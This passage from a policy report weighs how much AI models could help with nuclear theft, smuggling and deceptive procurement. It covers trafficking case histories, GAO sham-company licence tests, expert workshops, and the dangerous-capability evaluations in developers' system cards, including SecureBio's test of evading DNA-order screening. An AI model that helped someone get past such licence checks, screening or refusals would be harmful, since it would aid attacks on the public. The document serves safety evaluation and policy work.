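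Between 1992 and 1995, the typical thief was an employee who acted alone and was desperate for money. The record therefore supports the view that insiders matter most, but these insiders came up with the idea themselves. There is very little evidence in the record about whether an outsider could recruit an insider, with or without an AI model, though this is one of specialists' concerns.

Better information about the site would not have made much difference to someone like Smirnov, who knew the uranium and the paperwork from handling them in his job. He did get the idea from outside, from a newspaper.

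A possible exception is a plot in Russia's Chelyabinsk region, where a group of workers allegedly tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. The Russian security service announced in 1998 that it had stopped them before any material left the site. If real, this would be by far the largest case on the list, and several insiders conspiring is much more worrying than one poor engineer. But some Russian researchers suspect that the service's regional office made the story up to impress its headquarters, and no report of a trial ever followed.

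Excluding Chelyabinsk, the uranium in these cases contained about 11 kg of uranium-235 in total, based on the quantities and enrichments that Potter and Sokova give. The IAEA's rough measure for one device is 25 kg. No single theft reached the Category I threshold. Quantity was therefore an obstacle, at least in the cases that came to light. A group that wanted a bomb would have needed to find several of these thieves, who did not know one another and worked years apart, or one thief with far better access.

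### Plenty of sellers, hardly any buyers

Once they had the material, the thieves' greatest difficulty was selling it. In most of the cases from 1992 to 1995, the buyers were undercover police or intelligence officers, as they were in Georgia in 2006 and 2010. The buyer Ebisawa believed was an Iranian general was also undercover. Smirnov and the Prague group never found a buyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Smuggling and International Terrorism* found "little visible evidence" that terrorists or hostile states took part in the black market for stolen material.

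Smirnov wanted to know whether there was a market. He could have found out from an AI model, but an accurate answer would probably have discouraged him, since almost everyone known to have offered money for stolen uranium has been working for the police. Ohanyan's questions about enrichment and price were harder to answer, because measuring enrichment takes a physical instrument and there is no market to set a price. The people in Georgia in 2010 hoped for up to $50,000 a gram. At that rate 25 kg would cost $1.25 billion, but the figure reflects what an undercover operation seemed to promise them, not what any real customer has paid.

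Buyers have some reason to fear being swindled. In December 2001, Russian police arrested six members of an organised crime group near Moscow who were selling more than a kilogram of uranium as "weapons-grade". It was fuel enriched to 2.4%. A group that bought it would have lost its money and might have revealed itself, and advice from a language model could not have made the uranium weapons-grade.

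Undercover operations show that buyers can find sellers of nuclear material, since police officers posing as buyers did so several times. A Georgian official told the Arms Control Association's *HEU Smuggling Sting Raises Security Concerns* (2007) that once the authorities sent in buyers, they began to see "a huge flow of materials", though some of it was low-grade. A terrorist group with money and good local contacts might also have found sellers. But the police relied on agents who could meet people in person and on the trust of people in the trade, and an AI model can supply neither. The fake demand may also have attracted sellers who would not otherwise have come forward, in which case the police operations created part of the recorded trade.

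### Who caught them

Ordinary police work exposed far more of these cases than radiation detectors did. Of the 18 cases from the former Soviet Union, at least three ended in undercover purchases. In three others, police or customs authorities found the material while investigating something else. Two ended with a tip. The tip in Prague was anonymous. In the case near Murmansk, a suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer, and the co-worker went to the authorities.

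Only one of the 18 cases includes any report of a detector. In that case, Georgian police arrested four people in Batumi in 2000 with 920 g of uranium enriched to 30%, and radiation monitors may have detected them at the border. In a Bulgarian case from 1999, a customs officer became suspicious of a driver, found a document about uranium among his papers and searched the car thoroughly after the driver offered a bribe.

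People rarely discovered thefts by noticing that material was missing. In July 1993, however, security forces at a Russian naval base noticed that fuel rods were gone and arrested the thieves before the rods left the area. This case is evidently not among Allison's 18 documented cases, in which nobody had reported the seized material missing.

The small number of detector cases is weak evidence that detectors are useless, because very few detectors were in place in the 1990s. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2002) found that the US Energy Department had equipped eight border sites in Russia by then and hoped to equip nearly 60 more. Countries that received American equipment did not systematically report what it detected, so nobody could properly measure how well it worked. Detectors may also have discouraged people from trying to smuggle material.

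Still, these offenders mostly failed after they had crossed the border, or before they reached one. Help with getting past detectors would not have saved the group in Prague or the sellers in Tbilisi. Many of them made elementary mistakes that a general-purpose AI model might be good at preventing, even without any information about uranium. In a ten-stage plot like Levi's, small improvements of this kind would add up.

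However, this point is easy to overstate. Smirnov was caught because he came under suspicion for stealing equipment, and advice from an AI model could hardly have prevented the anonymous tip that exposed the Prague group. The IAEA characterises most trafficking incidents as amateur or opportunistic, with poor planning and little technical skill. Better advice might improve the planning, but it would not create a buyer for the material.

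Accounts differ on whether more capable offenders have been active recently. In 2024 the IAEA wrote that a few cases had looked better organised, but that none of those had happened for almost a decade. Physics Today, describing the agency's 2026 factsheet, places a few such cases within the past decade.

### GAO's undercover purchases

None of the seven cases involved tricking a legitimate supplier or a regulator. GAO has tested that route three times by having its own investigators try to obtain radioactive sources in the United States. The tests did not involve fissile material.

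Radioactive sources fall into Categories 1 (the most dangerous) to 5, which are separate from Categories I to III for nuclear material. A buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the states that share its work.

In 2007 GAO's investigators applied for licences for two sham companies. The NRC licensed one, and the investigators used the licence to get suppliers to agree to sell them radioactive sources. They withdrew the other application after state officials said they would visit the company first. The NRC then tightened its checks on new applicants.

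For *Nuclear Security* (2016), GAO investigators set up three fictitious companies and leased an empty space for each, without trying to make it look like a working business. Two of the companies failed to get a licence. The third got one and then secured commitments from sellers for a category 2 quantity of a material considered attractive for a dirty bomb. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* describes working groups that reviewed how regulators check applicants and verify licences, as part of a wider re-evaluation of the rules for category 3 sources.

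GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) focused on the sellers. This time the investigators used shell companies with counterfeit licences and rented no premises. Two vendors sold them category 3 radioactive sources, but a third order failed because someone spotted that the licence was fake. The NRC stressed that the public was never in danger, because GAO had designed the operation to keep control of the material.

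GAO wanted the NRC to immediately require vendors to check category 3 licences with the regulator. The NRC instead sent reminders of the existing requirements and relied on the slower process of writing a new rule, which its commissioners had ordered in December 2021, according to a letter from the NRC (2023). The two agencies still disagreed in October 2024. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it judges the risk of a dirty bomb mainly by deaths and direct injuries from radiation. Its own public guidance, however, expects the main damage to take other forms.

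Half of the eight attempts succeeded, so of all the routes, deceptive procurement has the clearest public evidence that words and documents can be enough. An AI model can write convincing business correspondence and could help someone who knows little about licensing sound experienced. But GAO's investigators did all this before ChatGPT existed, and for people with their skills, an AI model would mainly have added convenience. It would help a less capable group more, though nobody has tested how much more.

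Physical checks and checks with third parties also limited what a convincing story could achieve. A planned visit ended one attempt in 2007, and a licence check ended another in 2022. Better writing would not necessarily have got past either check.

The 50% figure does not apply to fissile material. Thousands of American companies have a legitimate use for radioactive sources, so an unfamiliar customer is not unusual. But highly enriched uranium has very few legitimate buyers, and the suppliers and governments involved generally know who they are, so a sham company would stand out at once. GAO's results are a better guide to how an AI model might help someone obtain material for a dirty bomb, which is a reason to consider requests about the two kinds of material separately.

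### Equipment for states

Governments have a much longer record of deceptive procurement, mostly to buy equipment. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that served the European enrichment consortium Urenco. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and helped build its enrichment programme. Later he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies and middlemen in several countries. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television a few months later.

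Khan was an insider too, but he took information. Unlike the uranium thieves, his network had real customers with a government's money. Even so, Libya never got a working enrichment plant from its purchases, which suggests that difficulties remain after a state buys the equipment. For a state in Libya's position, an AI model that could explain how to assemble and run the equipment might be more useful than one that helped to buy it. This supports treating enrichment as a separate subject for refusals.

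### What the record leaves out

Seizure records cover only failed attempts, so they leave out successful thefts. In some of the IAEA's cases, the seized material appeared to be a sample from a larger stock. Three related seizures, the last of them in Moldova, also suggest a larger stock. Someone may still have had the rest of that uranium when police caught the people with the sample.

At least one substantial loss remains unexplained. Up to 2 kg of uranium enriched to 90% disappeared from an institute in Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, sometime between 1992 and 1997. Russian inspectors who returned after the fighting found the buildings abandoned and the uranium gone. A senior official at the institute later put the amount at only 655 g and said it had turned up in Poland, but in another interview he conceded that the institute as a whole might have had 2 kg or more.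 Whoever took it probably needed little advice, because the war had already removed most of the protection.

Governments have also withheld much information about thefts or reported it unclearly. Potter and Sokova note that Georgia never reported the Sukhumi loss to the IAEA. Six of their 18 cases were missing from the agency's database at the time, including the Luch theft, which happened the year before its records begin. One Russian official reported 52 thefts of nuclear material, and a year later another reported at least 23 attempts in ten years. For 1993 to 2001, the IAEA listed 8.73 kg of stolen and recovered fissile material, while a Stanford University database listed more than 40 kg.

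These cases are a limited guide to setting priorities for AI refusals, because nearly all the offenders wanted to sell material for money. A terrorist group would be trying to buy material or steal it for its own use. If it stole the material, it would not have to find a buyer who might be an undercover police officer, which is the difficulty that stopped most of the recorded thieves. The absence of buyers therefore suggests that few groups have tried to get material, but it is much weaker evidence that a determined group would fail.

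None of the seven cases described here involved an AI model. Six ended by 2011, and police arrested Ebisawa in April 2022, more than seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Accounts of the IAEA's latest figures in Nuclear Engineering International, Nuclear News and Physics Today mention no such case from 2025 either. This is only weak evidence that AI played no part, because the agency publishes totals rather than case files, and the police may not know or reveal what software a suspect used.

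There are also too few incidents for a change to be visible. The IAEA (2025) classed only three of the incidents reported in 2024 as likely trafficking or malicious use, and the Group I total rose by nine between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Group I incidents with highly enriched uranium or plutonium averaged about one every two years between 1993 and 2023. If AI had doubled that rate at the start of 2024, the expected number of cases by the end of 2025 would be two instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

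## What nuclear security and AI experts concluded together

No AI model is publicly known to have played a part in a nuclear theft or smuggling case, so predictions about what AI might change rely heavily on expert judgement. The most relevant judgements come from a series of meetings in 2025 where nuclear security specialists and AI developers discussed theft and sabotage.

### The meetings in 2025

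The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) ran the meetings with the Frontier Model Forum, which paid for them. VCDNP is a think tank that Austria's foreign ministry and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies set up in 2010. Lackner and Kara describe two online sessions, in July and October, and several separate consultations. A half-day meeting and a panel discussion followed on 2 December. According to VCDNP, the panellists came from Interpol, the IAEA, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the forum.

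The organisers wanted to know which abilities of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, would most help someone planning to steal nuclear material or commit serious sabotage. They also asked how assessing this risk differs from assessing risks to computer networks or other infrastructure, which countermeasures would work best, and who could carry them out.

The discussion focused on theft of Category I material and on sabotage that would release enough radiation to harm people outside the site. The organisers left out radioactive sources to keep the scope narrow, although Lackner and Kara note that similar concerns apply to places that hold highly radioactive ones. The organisers also left out attacks on AI systems that nuclear sites run.

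Category I is a sensible focus if the worry is a bomb, but the confirmed thefts in the former Soviet Union all involved smaller amounts. The participants mostly considered an attack on a well-guarded site, which is very different from theft by an employee like Smirnov. The findings also contain little about finding sellers, crossing borders or deceiving a regulator.

### Where participants expected AI to help

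Lackner and Kara's three phases of an attack give the clearest picture of what the participants expected:

| Phase | What the attacker does | What a model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Decides which facility to attack | Conclusions from large amounts of scattered public information |
| Attack planning and skill building | Works out a detailed plan and acquires the skills for it | Specialist knowledge, draft plans and convincing messages to staff |
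| Execution | Carries out the attack | Help with cyber-attacks, and false data to mislead staff |

Participants generally expected AI to help attackers most with target selection and planning, because those phases depend most on gathering and processing information. The civilian nuclear industry publishes a great deal about its facilities, but Lackner and Kara argue that most attackers could not get much out of this material unaided because there is too much of it and it is too technical. AI would help less with execution, since somebody will probably still have to get inside the highest-risk sites. The participants therefore expected AI to make attackers quicker and better at picking a weak target, but did not expect it to create entirely new kinds of attack.

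Lackner and Kara put insider recruitment in the planning phase and treat it largely as a matter of writing persuasive messages. A case in Roecker's *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025) suggests that persuasion may not be the main problem. Scott Roecker, who works on securing nuclear materials at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, describes Ethan Melzer, an American soldier who in 2020 gave an extremist group classified details of the base in Turkey where his unit was about to go. Journalists later identified it as a base that houses US nuclear weapons. Melzer wanted to cause a massacre, and the plan did not involve theft. Nobody had recruited him while he was serving, because he had joined the army to further the group's aims. A group that can send its own members to apply for jobs has less need of an AI model to write persuasive messages to strangers.

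### Is sifting data a new ability?

Some of the experts pointed out that software could sift through large amounts of data long before the latest AI models existed. Lackner and Kara report this objection and accept that it leaves some uncertainty about how much uplift the newest models provide.

The objection matters because uplift is measured against the other tools available. If a group could get the same result from a search engine and some older software, a refusal would withhold very little. But older tools required someone who could write code, clean up the data and recognise what was important in it, while a current model requires only a question in ordinary language. So the uplift probably goes mainly to groups without technical staff. Lackner and Kara raise this possibility when they say that a model might help "even a less capable actor".

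The groups that would gain most from an AI model's programming help may not be the ones to worry about most. A group that could get past armed guards and then build a device could probably find a programmer too. If so, the model would add little for better-organised groups and would mostly help those that security would still stop. Nobody at the meetings appears to have tested this, and it would be less reassuring if a model also helped weaker groups organise themselves.

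### The forum's three capabilities of concern

The Frontier Model Forum published its own account of the findings on 30 January 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) arranges them by what a model can do instead of by the phase of an attack:

- Information synthesis: combining scattered public data to find possible weaknesses, which lowers the expertise and resources an attacker needs.
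- Attack planning and execution: drafting complicated plans, comparing scenarios and improving the plans in response.
- Manipulation of people and systems: producing believable but false messages or operating data, and identifying staff who might become insiders.

All three depend on finding and combining information about facilities and the people who work there. The forum thinks the industry's openness may have been less risky when members of the public had to request documents and read through them themselves. It calls the list preliminary and says only that such abilities could "theoretically" wear down existing barriers.

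The forum also thinks that nuclear material and facilities are better protected against AI-assisted attackers than biology or computer networks are, because of physical barriers and long-established security rules. One of those rules is "defence in depth", the use of several independent layers of protection so that an attacker has to defeat each of them. But Bunn's warning that security failures are not independent applies to these layers, and Lackner and Kara think a model might be able to identify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once. To the extent that a model can do this, the layers protect a site less well than the same number of truly independent layers would.

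### Who should act

Lackner and Kara, like the Frontier Model Forum, say that getting nuclear material is the main obstacle for a group that wants a crude device. That seems to support making help with acquisition the first thing AI systems refuse. But both sources say much of the remedy should come from nuclear sites and regulators.

Lackner and Kara say that responsibility should be shared but will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear side. Nuclear facilities are too varied and too secretive for any developer to anticipate every way a model could help someone attack them. Users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and some developers may never add any, through haste, ignorance or malice. Sites therefore have to assume that attackers will have capable AI whatever the leading companies do.

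The forum suggests that testing and strengthening the physical and cyber security of sites may deserve more attention than testing AI models, because the bottleneck is material rather than dangerous knowledge. It adds that theft relies mostly on general skills, so evaluators have little specifically nuclear knowledge to test a model for, unlike in biology or chemistry.

This is persuasive advice on where society should spend its next dollar. A stronger vault stops a thief whichever AI model the thief used, if any. But an AI company can't use this advice to decide which requests to refuse first.

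Relying on the sites also assumes that they will act. Roecker reports that security conditions in the countries with the greatest responsibility for nuclear material have deteriorated for the first time since the Nuclear Threat Initiative's index began, and that progress against insider threats has stalled. He thinks nuclear security is getting less attention than at any time in decades. An AI company can usually change a classifier in weeks or months, while a national regulator may take years to change its rules. Safeguards on models could be worth having in the meantime, even if they are the weaker defence.

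Lackner and Kara want nuclear sites to manage their data more carefully, examine physical and cyber security together, prepare for attackers who use AI to write code, check for impostors among their suppliers, and train staff to recognise approaches written by AI. They also want governments to reconsider how much to publish about nuclear facilities.

The experts' most specific request to developers is that models should not reconstruct non-public information about sensitive matters, such as a site's layout or the failures that would make it vulnerable. This rule is much easier to apply than "refuse help with theft" because it describes a kind of answer and does not require the model to work out why the user is asking. It could cover much of target selection and some planning, but it would not cover requests to forge a supplier's letter or draft a message to a disgruntled employee.

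Testing sites and testing models may also overlap more than the forum's suggestion implies. The December panellists noted that defenders can use AI too, and an operator might well use a frontier model to find out how much an outsider could infer from its published documents. To do that, the operator would have to ask the questions that a developer wants the model to refuse. Strict refusals of acquisition help would therefore obstruct the remedy that the experts prefer, unless security staff had some form of verified access.

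### A problem with secrets

To judge whether a model is helping with bomb design, an AI company needs nuclear experts and, often, classified information. This has discouraged companies from working on nuclear risk. Both accounts present a focus on theft and sabotage as a way around this obstacle, and the Frontier Model Forum says that looking at the security of sites and material avoids it.

Later in the same document, however, the forum explains that security procedures, weaknesses and threat scenarios are also often sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for AI companies to design tests or decide what level of risk is too high. Secrecy is therefore still a problem when the focus moves from bombs to theft. It may even be worse in one respect, because security secrets, unlike the physics of a bomb, differ from site to site and belong to many governments and operators.

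A partial solution may be possible because attackers can't see the classified information either. Testers could give a model only public documents. People with security clearances could then judge the results and tell the company only whether the model had come too close. The forum hopes to develop tests that don't use sensitive information but hasn't said what they would look like.

### How much weight the findings can bear

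Neither Lackner and Kara nor the forum names the workshop participants or says how many there were. The December events used the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Confidentiality helps officials speak frankly about weaknesses, but it also means outsiders can't tell how many people "some experts" refers to, or whether the doubters were the ones who knew most about AI.

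The two accounts are also not independent. They draw on the same meetings, and VCDNP's list of panellists identifies Kara as AI safety manager at the Frontier Model Forum. Case Lackner and Kara disclose that the forum funded the workshops and describe their work as independent research, but Kara's biographical note doesn't mention the job. The forum's members are AI companies, which would bear the cost of stricter safeguards, so a finding that most of the responsibility lies elsewhere suits them. This doesn't make the finding wrong. Governments have always been responsible for guarding nuclear material, and Case Lackner, a former IAEA nuclear security officer, had no obvious reason to shift work onto that profession. Still, the forum's interest in the result is a good reason to want people with a different funder to answer the same question.

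The larger weakness is that nobody measured anything. The participants gave no probabilities and did not compare people who had a model with people who didn't. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) shows what a more explicit estimate would need, by breaking down the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = rate of attempts × chance of success × severity

"Quicker" planning might mostly lead to more attempts, while a better choice of target would make an attempt more likely to succeed. The Vienna findings include both effects but don't estimate the size of either.

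*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared attack plans by non-experts who had a language model with plans by non-experts who had only public tools. Its nuclear scenario included acquiring material, transporting it and crossing a border. The paper confirmed meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons, a topic the Vienna meetings had set aside.

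The findings are also becoming dated. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. The experts who met in 2025 might now give cyber-attacks a larger place in the execution phase.

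### Other expert assessments

Other specialists have reached different conclusions, in some cases from the same facts. Nicolò Miotto's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (European Leadership Network, 2024) treats the scarcity of material as a reason to worry less about nuclear terrorism. Miotto expected language models to help terrorists more with chemical and biological weapons, because nuclear technology is complex and radiological material is hard to get. The point about complexity is reasonable, but the one about radiological material looks weaker given GAO's undercover purchases.

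The US Department of Homeland Security also reported on the subject in 2024, following an order from President Biden. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the department's warning that AI may give malign actors an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Because the warning covers four kinds of weapon together, it is little help in deciding how to treat any one of them. Axios' *DHS* (2024) covered the document as a biosecurity report, and the recommendations that CDO Magazine lists include using AI to develop vaccines and protective equipment.

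Roecker disagrees with the Vienna participants about where AI would matter most. He emphasises execution, including drones that use AI to attack particular people or safety systems. He also thinks AI could help with design, by making it faster to learn how to build a crude device. His account is a short list of possibilities with no estimates, so it can't settle the disagreement. But it shows that not all specialists who worry about nuclear material dismiss the danger of design help.

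*UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the British government is concerned about a different threat, cyber-attacks. Its 2026 National Risk Register warns that AI makes them faster and easier to launch, and lists attacks on civil nuclear sites under threats from states. According to the energy company EDF, the register's scenario involves disruption to normal operations while investigators check that critical systems are unaffected, with no danger to safety.

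In April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies held a broader meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in California. Its programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Case Lackner. An individual donor paid for the meeting, according to the centre's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD*. This makes it a useful check on the industry-funded meetings, though an imperfect one because the centre also co-founded VCDNP.

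The organisers' conclusions give AI companies more responsibility. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) say in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that developers have a "special responsibility" to anticipate nuclear and biological risks and should assess new abilities before releasing a model. They mention theft of material once, in a call for stronger defences against AI-enhanced attacks on facilities. Herzog and colleagues add that companies have often stopped short of restricting their own valuable models, and they want a standing forum in which developers and outside experts decide together which abilities need limits. Lackner and Kara had asked only for informal channels of communication. Some of the difference may arise because Asilomar also covered biology, in which dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from ordinary knowledge.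 The conference's secretariat adopted the principles, so they don't necessarily represent the views of everyone who attended.

The Vienna participants assumed that terrorists would use AI for planning, and there is now evidence that some do. Breaking Defense (2026) cites a study which found that the Nigerian extremist group Boko Haram was using AI to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices. These were conventional attacks, and guards at a nuclear site would be a much harder obstacle.

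### The forum's work since January 2026

The Frontier Model Forum said in January that it might go on to develop shared threat scenarios, tests for dangerous abilities, and better ways for the AI and nuclear industries to exchange information. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* includes radiological threats as well as nuclear ones, so its plans cover more than the Vienna meetings did.

By September 2026, the January update was the only item devoted to nuclear risk in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. The list also had five issue briefs on biology, the latest from 31 July, and newer papers on AI agents and on testing models in several languages. Nuclear risk may have a low priority, or the forum may have done work it hasn't published, since experts review its nuclear work before release and some may never become public. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether its member companies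 have agreed on what counts as dangerous help with theft.

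## What tests of AI models measure about acquisition and design

Before releasing a new model, AI companies usually test it for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results in a document called a system card. The fullest public account of nuclear testing is in the card that OpenAI (2024) published for o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Newer models are much more capable, so o1's scores are out of date, but the choice of questions still shows what a developer thought worth measuring.

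### OpenAI's nuclear tests of o1

OpenAI ran three tests:

| Test | Set-up | Result | Place of acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert conversations | Nine experts held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had no refusal training | 32 rated low risk, 10 medium | Not reported |
| General nuclear knowledge | 222 multiple-choice questions | o1 did 20% better than GPT-4o, an older model | Theft and diversion is one of the subjects |
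| Expert knowledge | 87 multiple-choice questions | o1 scored 70% | Four of ten topics |

For the conversations, OpenAI recruited specialists with experience in industry and government, taught them its risk levels and tested their understanding with a 20-question quiz. The specialists then tested how much the model could help someone create a nuclear or radiological weapon. They initially rated four conversations high, but other experts reviewed these and lowered all four ratings. The finished version of o1, with its refusal training, refused every prompt that the experts had rated medium or high, and OpenAI rated its nuclear risk low. OpenAI describes the conversations as covering steps in weapons development but doesn't report how many, if any, were about getting nuclear material.

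Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote both sets of questions. The larger one tests nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on subjects that matter for preventing the spread of weapons. The smaller one requires expert and "tacit" knowledge, the know-how that people pick up from practice. OpenAI says that the smaller set has nine topics but lists ten. Four of them concern acquisition or detection:

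- legal purchase of radioactive isotopes that a buyer could put to another use
- illicit acquisition of industrial isotopes
- illicit acquisition of medical isotopes
- evasion of radiation detectors

The other six are radiation exposure, the design of devices that disperse radioactive material, two kinds of sabotage, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices.

OpenAI was already testing knowledge about acquisition in 2024, but mostly about acquiring radioactive sources. None of the ten topics explicitly covers theft of fissile material. Some of the 222 general questions cover theft of nuclear material, but OpenAI gives no separate score for them.

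### What a correct answer shows

A multiple-choice test can show that a model lacks knowledge. If o1 had failed most of the 87 questions, its advice on these subjects would have been poor. A good score shows that the model has factual knowledge, so it might catch a user's mistakes, which Levi's car manual cannot do.

A theft requires things that exams don't test. A plotter has to work out what to ask, whereas the writer of an exam question has already decided what matters and put the right answer on the page. A theft also depends on the guards, locks and staff at a particular site on a particular day, while exams cover general facts. The guards and staff can also react to what the plotter does, but nobody reacts to the answers in an exam.

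Reading a score of 70% as a 70% chance of success would therefore overstate the danger. If a plan depended on ten facts and a model got each one right 70% of the time, it would get all ten right only about 3% of the time. The 3% figure understates the danger, though, because a plotter could check the answers against other sources.

The single score also doesn't show how well o1 did on acquisition. The model answered about 61 of the 87 questions correctly and 26 incorrectly. If the ten topics had equal numbers of questions, about 35 questions covered acquisition or detection. o1 could have answered all 35 correctly, or only 9 (26%) if all its mistakes were on those topics. Even a separate score for each topic would be unreliable, because with eight or nine questions per topic, one lucky guess would raise a topic's score by more than ten percentage points.

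Neither nuclear set had a human baseline, so a reader can't tell whether 70% is better or worse than a nuclear engineer would score. OpenAI did more in biology. It divided the making of a biological weapon into five stages, including acquisition, and reported that o1 without refusal training did well on the acquisition stage. It compared o1's answers with those of experts who had internet access. It also had six biologists use o1 for a week to answer questions about biological threats, and all six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. Dividing the nuclear tests into similar stages would have answered much of the question about nuclear refusals.

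On the 87 multiple-choice questions, o1 scored about the same with its refusal training as without it, even though many of the topics were sensitive. The trained model had refused the experts' riskier prompts, so it most likely treated the exam questions as harmless, as most of them probably were. One premise of the argument for guarding acquisition first is that refusals can withhold acquisition help, and these scores are therefore not evidence for or against it.

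Secrecy also limited OpenAI's testing of both acquisition and design. OpenAI wrote that it used no classified information, and that a comprehensive test of weapons development and of how governments secure nuclear and radiological material would need the US Energy Department.

### Nuclear tests in later system cards

OpenAI used the two question sets again in early 2025 to test o3-mini and GPT-4.5. That April, the company removed nuclear risk from the list of dangers it tracks most closely, and its main capability results no longer included nuclear scores. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that in July 2025 the company decided, as a precaution, to treat a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks as having high capability in biology and chemistry.

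The 2026 cards follow the same plan. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The capability tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the latter published on 17 November for the company's newest models, come under the same three headings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two models, as "critical", the top level, in cybersecurity and "high" in the other two categories. The model has no nuclear rating, and so none for acquiring nuclear material.

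According to its 2025 model cards, Anthropic ran no nuclear tests of its own and relied on the US nuclear security agency. Anthropic does not publish the agency's results. Its 2026 cards set out two thresholds, which cover only chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had both reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

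Google assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one category. Its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had not reached the level in this category at which Google would require extra safeguards. A combined verdict is reasonable for deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't help in deciding what the model should refuse, because a model that is weak at bomb design and strong at planning thefts could get the same verdict as one with the opposite strengths.

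Companies now publish less about how they test models on nuclear topics, even though the models have become far stronger. They may still be running these tests and may have good reasons not to publish the results. But outsiders can't use the newest cards to compare how much models help with acquisition and with design.

### Tests by the US government

The Energy Department was supposed to fill part of this gap. On 24 October 2024, six weeks before OpenAI published the o1 card, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He gave the department 120 days to develop a way to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, using classified information where necessary. It had 180 days to complete its first evaluations and 270 days to send the President an assessment, and it was to send further assessments at least once a year.

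All three deadlines fell after Biden had left office. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, and three days later he told officials to review what the government had done under it, including the memorandum. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept government testing of frontier models for national security risks but dropped the timetable. Under the plan, a centre in the Commerce Department would lead the testing, working with agencies that have the relevant weapons expertise.

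Biden had asked for reports to the President, not the public, so the lack of published results is poor evidence about how much testing took place. The Energy Department would be a good choice to test whether models help people acquire nuclear material, because its nuclear security agency maintains US weapons and helps other countries protect their material. The agency employs people who could judge a bomb design and people who could judge a plan to steal nuclear material from storage. It is not publicly known whether anyone has asked the theft experts to examine a model.

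### A test of acquisition in biology

Biology has a problem similar to deceptive procurement. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests to keep dangerous sequences from the wrong people. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tests whether an AI model could help someone get past that screening.

The GPT-6 Astra card includes SecureBio's results. A version of the model without refusals scored 0.728, the highest so far but only slightly above its predecessor's 0.726. That version also produced the first answer to earn full marks on both of SecureBio's criteria. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability, so they could not say whether it would work in practice.

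SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the next round, which tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had switched off the separate biological classifiers to see how the model behaved without them. This version rarely refused the screening questions, although earlier models had refused them. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The corrected model refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so users would probably have had some protection anyway.

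This is the best public evidence that developers can measure whether a model refuses to help with acquisition and fix failures before release. A test for one particular kind of help revealed an unintended gap, which OpenAI closed. Without the test, OpenAI might have missed it, because a model can refuse questions about making a pathogen and still answer questions about ordering the parts. A model could have a similar gap for nuclear material, and no published nuclear test would detect it.

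The comparison is limited because requests about DNA screening use specialised terms that a model can easily recognise, while deceiving a licensing office or a supplier mostly takes ordinary business correspondence. A nuclear version of SecureBio's test would probably work best where the user has to mention the material or the licence.

### Planning

The closest thing to a published result on theft planning comes from tests for chemical and biological risk. Red-teamers in those tests called Claude Mythos 5.1 very strong at operational tradecraft (working without attracting attention) and logistics, according to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Neither skill is specific to biology or chemistry, and both would be useful to someone organising a theft.

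Still, the red teamers gave an expert impression and did not measure uplift, since no control group attempted the same plans without the model. Their scenarios also concerned weapons made from materials that a group can mostly obtain without robbing a guarded site. Stealing Category I material means overcoming armed guards who expect an attempt, and a model that is good at organising a secret laboratory may or may not be good at that. The red teamers' verdict makes it more plausible that Mythos 5.1 could help plan a theft, and it is a reason to run a proper test.

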